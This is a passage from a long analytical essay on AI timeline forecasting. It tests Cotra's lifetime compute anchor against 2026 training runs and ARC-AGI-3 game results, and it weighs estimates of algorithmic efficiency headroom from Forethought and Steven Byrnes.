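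In the same interview, Patel gave a rough measure of the difference between the two kinds of learning. Llama 3's parameters hold about 0.07 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. When the trained model reads a prompt, it keeps a working record of about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times more. Karpathy compared the information in the parameters to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the working record to working memory. This would explain why a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its prompt.

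On this measure, a brain looks more like the prompt than like pre-training. Zheng and Meister's ceiling of 50 terabytes for the synapses, spread over 10^9 seconds, allows about 400,000 bits per second of life. However, these figures are storage capacities, which can far exceed the information stored. A model uses 320 kilobytes to keep track of a word that can be written in a few bytes, and people may use only about 10 bits of what they perceive each second. At three tokens a second, 10 bits would still be about 50 times what Llama 3 retained per token from pre-training, but that gap is far smaller than the 35-million-fold gap between the prompt and pre-training.

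If Amodei and Karpathy are right, forecasters have been applying the lifetime compute anchor to the wrong stage. It would help estimate how much computation a finished model needs to learn a job, but not how much pre-training requires.

### Two objections to the pairing

Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that he doesn't think pre-training has a human counterpart. It is meant to do the work of both evolution and childhood but doesn't closely resemble either. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. Evolution may also have given people things that text doesn't supply. Sutskever described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. He could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible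 financial decisions. Emotions may be a built-in signal of whether things are going well, which would let people learn long before they see a final result.

Sutskever's main claim is that models generalise much worse than people do. He imagines one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who practises for 100 and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks AI models resemble the first, only more so. Evolution could explain why people see and move so well, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to explain people's ability at them. He therefore concludes that people have a better learning method.

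Erdil used the recency of these skills to predict that AI would master them early. The two arguments are compatible, since one is about how well a model eventually performs and the other is about how much practice it needs. Human generalisation also has limits. Hernandez-Garcia points out that people are surprisingly bad at recognising upside-down faces, even though they see upright ones all day. People may seem to generalise well partly because they have had so much relevant experience.

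Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to the idea of a training stage. He thinks all animals learn all the time, by trying things and adjusting according to the results. In September 2025, he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that babies wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them the right movements. A language model, by contrast, learns from examples of what a person did in some situation, and it will never receive such examples once deployed. He said that supervised learning, which uses examples that come with the correct answer, "is not something that happens in nature", and noted that squirrels don't go to school.

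Patel argued that no one could work out alone how to find, catch and safely prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a thin layer on top of trial and error and learning to predict. He said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Rothschild (2026) partly answers this question in *The New Associationism* by comparing next-word prediction in models with sensory prediction in brains. Correct answers matter in training because a learner can compare its guesses with them and adjust, but nobody has to write them by hand. When a model predicts the next word, the text supplies the answer, and a brain that predicts what it will see or hear next gets its corrections in the same way. Rothschild grants that supervised learning in the literal sense doesn't occur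 in nature, but thinks nature may have found ways of turning its problems into supervised ones. He also warns that almost any problem can be redescribed like this, so doing so is interesting only if it leads to a system that learns.

Children also get more explicit correction than Sutton acknowledges. Hernandez-Garcia mentions parents who point at things and name them, and young zebra finches, which rely on feedback from an adult female when they learn to sing. Sutton's claim about action is better supported. Pre-training resembles the life of the kitten in the basket, which had no control over what it saw. If he is right about how much that matters, pre-training is a poor match for both childhood and evolution, since evolution selected animals by what they did.

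Sutton seems to have softened his position slightly since then. In an interview for the investment firm Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

If pre-training stands in for evolution, we should compare AI with human learners by giving both something new and measuring how much experience each needs to learn it. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) does this with small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares, has a few buttons, and in some games can also click on a square. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, with later levels combining earlier lessons in harder ways, and people can finish a game within about 20 minutes.

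The designers tried to keep learned knowledge from helping players. The games contain no words, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". Players need only the kinds of expectation that Spelke studies in babies: that objects persist, that some things fall or bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The designers also checked that an automated player pressing buttons at random for a million steps couldn't pass the levels after the first.

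Scores depend on how many actions a player takes compared with people playing for the first time. Thinking does not affect the score. According to *Schema* (2026), which tests an AI agent on these games, later levels count for more and the penalty for extra actions is quadratic. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets about a quarter of the credit for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets about 1%. A very low score can therefore come from solving levels inefficiently as well as from not solving them.

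In March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%. That changed within six months.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best leading model | Under 1% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The models named above are all OpenAI's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's two figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The score list in ARC Prize's *Results* also gives 99% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 98% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but it doesn't specify the setup.

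The two setups differ in what the model can remember. The Decoder reports that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a model in the standard setup has only the notes it writes for itself, while the adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Across its reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapted setup and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one.

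ARC Prize prefers the standard setup for comparing companies and thinks a truly general AI should be able to handle it. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because human players keep their train of thought between moves.

In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median for each level only from those who finished it, leaving out everyone who gave up. Once a leading model works out how a game behaves, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

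Judging by price, Astra did a lot of computing for each action. A run through the test's 55 hidden games cost $17,332, or about $315 a game. People received about $13 per game they attempted, plus bonuses, and ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. OpenAI's prices are a loose guide to computation, but the training experiments showed the same pattern, in which heavy computation can make up for scarce experience.

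The interpretation of these results depends heavily on which stage of training counts as childhood. In the platform game that Dubey and colleagues used, people needed about 3,000 key presses and a program starting from nothing needed 4 million. Astra needs fewer moves than people do, but only after training on an enormous amount of text and an unknown number of practice tasks. Someone who counts all that training as the model's experience will conclude that it learns far less efficiently than a person, while someone who treats it as an inheritance will conclude that AI now learns new games more efficiently than people.

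### What the games leave out

The human players were adults, so they had the advantage of their genes and a whole childhood, which for many of them included years of video games. The designers' precautions reduce this advantage but can't remove it. ARC-AGI-3 therefore compares in-context learning with what an adult can learn in an afternoon, which is near the short-term end of Amodei's scale. It doesn't show that any stage of AI training resembles growing up.

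Part of the early gap between people and AI may have come from seeing rather than learning. *DiG-bench* (2026), which presents a set of discovery games played in text, offers some evidence. It reports that when five ARC-AGI-3 games were rewritten as short strings of characters, Google's Gemini needed 29 steps per level and people needed 47. The copies weren't exact because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, and text is an awkward medium for people. But people's advantage must have depended at least partly on eyesight.

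Practice may also explain some of the improvement. When ARC Prize tested an earlier Gemini on its older puzzles, the model used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code. ARC Prize concluded that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data, and that developers could generate and solve millions of similar ones. If developers have done the same with games, the models resemble Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice. The hidden games are meant to keep such practice from raising scores, but they can do so only if they differ enough from the 25 public ones.

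ARC Prize itself says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. They also last only minutes. Patel illustrates what is missing with his video editor, who spends months learning what he likes and what his audience watches, and is much more useful after six months than on the first day. A model can do a decent job on his transcripts, but he has found no way to help it improve as an employee would.

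Patel suggested to Amodei that programming has been an exception because the code serves as a memory that a newcomer can read. Amodei replied that a model can then learn what it needs from its input alone. An engineer might need six months to understand a company's software, while a model can take all of it as input and start work. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at an ordinary pace, so Amodei compares it to days or weeks of human learning. Much of what Patel's editor knows, though, is probably not written down.

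Current AI inputs are far too short to hold the language in the lifetime data anchor. Someone who has heard and read 200 million words by adulthood has taken in about 270 times as many tokens as a million-token input can hold, not counting anything seen or touched. Storing that many tokens the way Llama 3 does would take about 85 terabytes of fast memory, more than Zheng and Meister's upper limit for the storage capacity of the whole brain. Newer designs store less per token, and Amodei regards longer inputs as an engineering problem. But Patel noted that input lengths had stayed roughly the same for about two years after growing quickly, and that users report worse results when they fill the input.

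The alternative is for a model's parameters to keep changing while it works, as synapses do. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network has already learned. Sutton calls this "totally curable" and has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sutskever expects something similar, and compared a superintelligent AI to a brilliant 15-year-old who still has to learn to be a doctor or a programmer. In February 2026, Amodei thought there was a good chance of solving the problem within a year or two, and estimated that an AI that could match an editor with six months' experience was one to three years away.

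## What happened when training runs passed the lifetime figure

Whichever stage of AI training best matches childhood, developers had passed the lifetime compute anchor of 10^24 FLOP by April 2022, when Google released PaLM, a language model trained with about 2.5 times that much compute. Epoch AI estimates the size of training runs from public evidence, and as of September 2026 the largest run known to it was still the one for Grok 4. Elon Musk's company xAI released that model in July 2025 after training it with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes of brain computation.

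| Released | Model | Training FLOP | Lifetimes of brain computation | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 | Write fluent paragraphs and copy a simple task from a few examples |
| April 2022 | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 | Solve a little over half of a set of school maths problems by working in steps |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | Pass a simulated version of the exam for US lawyers |
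| February 2025 | Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 | Solve many competition maths problems when given time to reason |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | Answer most graduate-level science questions, but solve only about one in six of ARC Prize's harder puzzles |

None of these models was transformative in Cotra's sense, which would mean something like 30% annual growth in the world economy.

The run sizes are estimates. xAI disclosed enough about its hardware for outsiders to estimate Grok 3's total fairly precisely, but Epoch AI has to infer many other totals from benchmark scores. On models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of about 2.2 on average. An error of that size hardly matters for the comparison with 10^24, because by mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models that probably used at least ten times that amount.

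The record has not risen since Grok 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed in its central scenario that the largest runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, which would have raised the record to about 3 × 10^27 by September 2026. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after a very large pre-training run, may be one reason for the pause. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he thinks OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model.

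Companies keep their totals secret, so larger runs may exist. But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that outsiders had assumed far more. The total includes both pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Replying to that post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5, one of the largest Claude models, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is consistent with McCandlish's statement because he said "most" and not "all".

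Capability kept rising while the largest known run stayed the same size. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. The same issue reports that a model anyone can download built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. But AI still falls short of doing a whole job. In an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in which six models tried 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Epoch concluded that the models could not yet replace its staff.

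### Converting the runs into 2020 terms

Raw FLOP are the right thing to compare with the brain's 10^24, but Cotra's medians under the lifetime hypothesis, 10^27 before her last correction and 10^28 after it, assume the algorithms of 2020. Researchers have since found ways to get more out of each FLOP, so a fair test has to credit recent runs with those gains:

Effective compute = training FLOP × (yearly gain)^(years since 2020)

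If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025 are equivalent to 243 times as many FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or about 1.2 × 10^29. That is 120 times Cotra's earlier median and 12 times her later one.

The yearly gain is the least certain number in this calculation. Cotra assumed that the requirement under the lifetime hypothesis would halve only every 3.5 years, a gain of about 1.2-fold a year. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 to match the performance of the earliest, AlexNet, and found that the computation needed halved about every 16 months.

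A more recent measurement also gives a rate well below threefold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a typical model design and a typical public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the designs on the collections in different combinations. Better text made training 12 times more efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

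| Basis for the yearly gain | Yearly gain | Gain from 2020 to 2025 | Grok 4 in 2020-style FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption for the lifetime hypothesis | 1.2-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| Hernandez and Brown's image classifiers | 1.7-fold | 13-fold | 7 × 10^27 |
| Patel and Han's small language models | 1.9-fold | 24-fold | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| Epoch AI's estimate, which Alexander uses | 3-fold | 243-fold | 1.2 × 10^29 |

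Grok 4 is above 10^27 in every row, but clearly above 10^28 only in the last row. Under Cotra's own assumption, it fell short of her final median by a factor of seven.

Her assumption is almost certainly too low, because she allowed a total gain of only about 100-fold by the end of the century, and a threefold yearly gain would reach that in a little over four years. The 1.9-fold figure is harder to dismiss, but Patel and Han's runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, 50 million times less than Grok 4. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small runs and a lot in large ones, so the measured gain depends on the size of the run. In his invented example, a design is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Small experiments therefore probably understate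 the gain for the largest models.

Anthropic's disclosure supports the same conclusion. If models trained with under 10^26 FLOP in 2026 outperform Grok 4, the computation needed for that level of ability fell at least fivefold in under a year and a half. But Grok 4's training may have been unusually inefficient, in which case part of that drop is a difference between the two companies.

"2020-style FLOP" also becomes less meaningful at this scale. A model with GPT-3's balance of parameters and text would need about 170 trillion tokens to use 10^29 FLOP, four times as many as the largest recent training sets contain. The conversion therefore compares Grok 4 with a run that nobody could have carried out in 2020, whatever their budget.

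A single total also doesn't show how a developer divided the computation between stages of training. Faisal reports that on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 and its reasoning model o1 scores 142.5. According to Epoch AI, the reasoning training behind o1 probably took less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's pre-training. GPT-4.5 took about 70% more total computation than GPT-4o but scores only 137. The 70% figure is a little circular, since Epoch infers both totals from benchmark scores. Cotra's formula has no separate term for a stage of training that improves capabilities so much more per FLOP, so the conversion has to count it as an improvement in algorithms. Epoch dates a near-doubling in the index's rate of growth to April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived.

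The pace may have changed again in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) look at how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text before any reinforcement learning. The error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Bigger runs could explain some of that, but Anthropic's error has also started falling faster, and most of its runs used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than that on one model. The developer would still need enormous computation for experiments and for generating training data, which the total for the final run doesn't include.

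### Why the forecast was about twenty years late

Cotra's median date for an affordable transformative model was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. In his 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. He draws on John Crox's 2025 report card, which graded Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model. Davidson's version had mostly similar inputs but added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

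Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computing well, even though the boom in data centres came later. Their main error was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. They also made a smaller error by not accounting for training runs getting longer. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

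The table shows when effective compute would reach Cotra's medians if it grew steadily at each rate from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in mid-2020.

| Hypothesis | Median FLOP | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3 × 10^34 | 2040 | 2031 |
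| Long-horizon neural network | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra expected the growth in spending to slow down, so her dates were later than those in the 3.6-fold column. Still, the table shows how much the dates depend on the growth rate. Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers and got 2030, close to when the faster rate reaches the medium-horizon median.

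Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the forecast. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown, then slowed their trend because researchers can improve more easily on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative task nobody has yet performed. Alexander thinks the opposite happened, because image classification was an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while language models still had lots of room. But Hernandez and Brown's unaltered trend would have given about 70% a year, still far below 200%, so the choice of evidence caused more of the error than the adjustment did.

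Two early critics came close to spotting the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also objected that she had used a fixed rate instead of a range. A range would have put more probability on early dates. Her model assigned less than 10% to dates as early as the one Alexander now regards as typical.

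Alexander's favourable verdict on the anchors is weaker support for them than it seems, because he also finds that dropping all of them except a brain-sized model with feedback over hours to days barely changes the forecast. A better date is therefore little evidence for the anchors. The corrected date of 2030 also agrees with other forecasters' current expectations, which is a much weaker test than agreeing with an actual outcome.

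In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to transform the economy, a lower bar than doing everything people do. In her predictions for 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would automate nearly all AI research by the end of the year and a 5% chance that it would outperform top human experts.

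Her successors have mostly stopped basing their forecasts on the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extrapolates from the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Its milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

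### What companies with money to spend have done

Cotra argued against low requirements partly on the grounds that companies could already have paid for a transformative model if one were cheap, and none had. Companies now have far more money. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to SpaceX's May 2026 share prospectus. Epoch reports that Anthropic spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At about the same price per FLOP, one month's payment would buy 10^27 FLOP, ten times the upper limit McCandlish gave for most of the 2026 models.

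Anthropic could therefore have trained much larger models and mostly chose not to. By Cotra's reasoning, it must doubt that simply making a run ten times larger would produce a transformative model. This is better evidence than she had in 2020, when nobody knew whether companies had considered such a run. But it only covers scaling up current methods, and Anthropic also needs its computers to serve customers and run experiments.

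The high valuations of AI companies might seem to support the opposite answer, since investors, if they are well informed, perhaps expect something transformative soon. *A Letter a Day* (2026), an investment newsletter, described three loss-making AI companies that planned to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion each. *The State of AI Report 2026*, the annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer.

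The valuations are too low to show that. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so growth of 30% instead of 3% would add about $32 trillion in the first year, more than ten times the combined value of three companies worth $1 trillion each. Investors must either think such growth is unlikely or expect the companies to capture little of it. The same prices would also make sense if AI became a large but ordinary industry.

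The prices could also be wrong. Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, argues that the US stock market is in a bubble, which he defines as prices more than two standard deviations above their long-term trend. *The next bubble to pop*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, adds that AI might be enormously valuable to society and still disappoint shareholders, because competition could reduce profits. So high valuations weaken the old argument that nobody believes in AI enough to pay for it, but they provide very little evidence about how much computation a transformative model needs.

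### Did the lifetime anchor fail?

The argument that the yardstick failed is that developers passed 10^24 FLOP in 2022 and 10^26 in 2025, and no transformative model appeared. This refutes the view that matching a brain's lifetime computation would be enough with whatever algorithms were available. It doesn't refute the brain as an existence proof, since what was missing could be a better way to learn.

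Even if Grok 4's training run was equivalent to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, it only passed the median of Cotra's distribution for the lifetime hypothesis. That distribution has a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, so somewhat under half of its probability is still above 10^29 FLOP. Under her rule that a hypothesis loses weight when part of its range is ruled out, the lifetime hypothesis should fall from 5% to between 2% and 3%, assuming that the other hypotheses lost almost nothing.

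A more favourable view is that the lifetime anchor deserved more than 5% weight, because AI became useful much earlier than the larger anchors suggested. In 2020 it was reasonable to expect a model at 10^29 effective FLOP to be far from doing skilled work, but by 2026 models were writing software and finding security flaws. Someone who puts the requirement at 10^41 has to explain why AI can do so much with a trillionth of that compute.

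But AI came early mostly because effective compute grew faster than Cotra expected. At her growth rate, it would have reached 10^29 in about 2030, but it did so in 2025. The speed of progress is therefore evidence against her growth rate and little evidence about her compute requirements. The short-horizon hypothesis, with a median of 10^31, fits impressive but not yet transformative AI at 10^29 just as well as the lifetime hypothesis does, and its prior probability was four times as high. I think the evidence has made the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses less likely, and most of the probability they lost should go to the short and medium horizons.

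Alexander also favours that middle range, though for a debatable reason. He notes that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, so he rules out the shortest horizon. He doubts that AI needs horizons of years, since people can break most projects into shorter pieces. But he is using METR's measure of how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. A model could learn from feedback every few seconds and still end up able to do a day's work.

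It may also be impossible to score the anchor. Uncertainty in the conversion alone puts Grok 4 anywhere between 10^27 and 10^29, and Cotra's median is in the middle of that range. The milestone is also vague. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue is only about a thousandth of world output, so AI is clearly not transformative yet by her original definition. But that definition depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI as well as on what it can do, so a company could finish training a transformative model years before economic growth reflected it.

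This objection holds for precise scores but is too strong for rough ones. A factor of 100 in the conversion is small compared with the 13 orders of magnitude between Cotra's lifetime and evolution medians, so the date when transformative AI arrives will still be evidence for some of her hypotheses over others. The lifetime hypothesis will be the hardest to refute because it covers such a wide range. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, it will not reach 10^33, one standard deviation above the median, until 2029, and about a sixth of the hypothesis's original probability would still remain.

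## Using the lifetime figure to estimate how efficient AI training can become

The largest training runs now use hundreds of times the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP, so that figure is little help in predicting when AI will match people. Some forecasters use it instead to estimate how much computation AI training wastes. If a brain learns a profession on 10^24 FLOP and an AI needs 10^28, then better algorithms might reduce the computation needed by a factor of up to 10,000.

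The size of that gap matters most if AI takes over AI research. New chip factories and power stations take years to build, but a better algorithm works immediately on the chips a company already owns. AIs might therefore improve their successors very quickly until they ran out of better algorithms to find.

### Calculating the headroom

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published two versions of the calculation in 2025. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives the short version, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives the details.

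Davidson and Houlden begin with an AI that can do all the work of AI researchers. They suppose that training it takes 10^28 FLOP, and that once trained it does as much useful research per FLOP as a human expert's brain. The expert's training took 10^24 FLOP, so the AI's training was 10^4 times less efficient. They widen this to between 10^2 and 10^6 because both training figures are uncertain. The short version uses a projected 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6, which gives a gap of 10^5.

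They then estimate how far a learner could surpass the brain:

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More experience, to suit the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all of the training on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
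| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Copies that share their thoughts directly, without language | 3 to 10 times |
| All of these multiplied together | 10^4 to 10^14 times |

The physical constraints include slow signals between distant parts of the brain and synapses that can adjust only to what happens near them. The figure for genetic variation comes from a rough calculation in which doubling the computation in a lifetime is equivalent to gaining about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points is equivalent to ten times the computation.

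Davidson and Houlden thought 10^14 was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they cut the range to between 10^4 and 10^10. Multiplying by the gap between the AI and the brain gives total headroom of 10^6 to 10^16. The short version estimates 10^9 to 10^15, with a midpoint of about 10^12. It puts the potential gain from better chip technology at about 10^6 and from making more chips on Earth at about 10^5, so software accounts for about half of the available orders of magnitude.

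These figures describe how much more capable an AI could become on the same training computation. They don't imply that anyone could train a human-level AI on 10^14 FLOP (10^24 divided by 10^10). Davidson and Houlden think training runs can shrink by much less than that, because at some point there is too little computation to learn anything complicated.

### Weak points in the calculation

The estimate of the AI's training compute may be too high. Forethought projected 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6 by assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The largest run Epoch AI knows of used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26. If a run of 10^26 FLOP produced an AI that could replace human researchers, the gap to the brain would be a factor of 10^2 and the total headroom would be 10^6 to 10^12. Part of this reduction in headroom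 reflects gains that developers have already made, since better algorithms are one reason they can use smaller runs.

The range for the gap is also too narrow. Carlsmith's plausible speeds for the brain imply that a lifetime takes anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. For a run of exactly 10^28 FLOP, the gap is then already between 10^2 and 10^6, before allowing for any uncertainty about the run.

The largest gain in the table has the least support. It comes from applying DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter to a brain with 10^14 synapses and perhaps 10^9 samples of experience. This implies that a smaller brain with a longer childhood could do as well with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation. Davidson and Houlden admit that brains may follow a different rule.

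There is good reason to think they do. DeepMind fitted its models' prediction error with an equation of this form:

Error = floor + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

More parameters shrink only the middle term, so even infinitely many would cut the data needed for a given error only about tenfold, as Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. If the equation described brains, a person with 10^9 samples could do no better than a well-balanced model trained on 10^10 tokens, a thirtieth of what GPT-3 had. People are far more capable than that, and Patel concludes that they are on a different curve. In that case, we can't use DeepMind's rule to show that the brain is short of experience. Without that row, the gains multiply to between about 10^3 and 10^9.

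*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* bases its estimates of the other gains on interviews with various people about possible improvements, with others reviewing the results. One of the two researchers explained this in a comment on the LessWrong version, calling the estimates "especially speculative" and accepting that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range they used.

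### From headroom to speed

Davidson and Houlden's forecast of how fast AI could improve itself depends on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress speeds up, because each improvement lets a company run enough extra AI researchers to find the next one sooner.

Their median value for r is 1.2 when AI takes over the research, and they assume that it falls steadily to zero at the limit, so it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress accelerates for just under two orders and then slows down. The acceleration lasts about 2.7 orders if the limit is 16 orders away, and one order if it is 6 away.

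The model gives a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen within one year, and an 18% chance for ten years of progress. Davidson and Houlden say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. A tenfold error in the lifetime figure changes the headroom by only one order of magnitude, so the exact number of FLOP in a childhood matters less than r in this model.

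### Byrnes's case for a cheap human-level learner

Forethought's model closes the gap to the brain through many improvements, but Steven Byrnes thinks a single discovery could close it. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), he assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm very unlike today's neural networks, and that researchers will eventually work it out. On those assumptions, he considers it plausible (more than 25% likely) that training a transformative model would cost less than $10 million, and that industrial-scale systems would be less than ten years away.

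On those assumptions, Cotra's reasons for giving the lifetime hypothesis a weight of only 5% don't apply. Companies with money to spare could not have used an algorithm that nobody had discovered, and the amount of data today's models need is little evidence of how much a different kind of learner would need.

Byrnes also objects to Cotra's factor of 1,000 for the inferiority of human engineering. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second already estimates what a computer needs to do the brain's work, so he thinks a further penalty counts the same inefficiency twice. By his estimate, simulating a brain takes 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times what a brain uses, and he thinks it would be absurd to multiply this by another 1,000 because human artefacts are generally worse than natural ones. A commenter replied that 200 kilowatts is far too high, since a modern AI chip can do 10^15 simple operations per second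 on about 250 watts. The double-counting argument doesn't depend on the power figure.

He thinks the correct factor is well below 1. Some circuits of about 30 neurons do nothing except send a wave of activity around in a loop. A computer could simulate every neuron and connection, but a programmer who knew what the circuit was for could replace it with one line of code that computes a sine wave. If engineers understood the brain's learning algorithm equally well, they could write it directly without simulating the neurons.

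In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes drops the qualifier "for the sake of argument" and expects one gaming graphics card to be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation used for the language models of 2022. Based on GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, this is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the lifetime figure. A card performing 10^15 operations a second would need about eight months.

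His main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million copies of much the same unit, which start out with random connections and learn from experience. The instructions for building it must fit in a small genome. Evolution also had little time between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which gets its content from experience, and a steering subsystem that guides it.

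Byrnes expects that once such an algorithm does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take at most about 30 person-years of more work. Tens of thousands of people and groups could then afford to train one, and governments would gain little by monitoring large data centres.

### Objections

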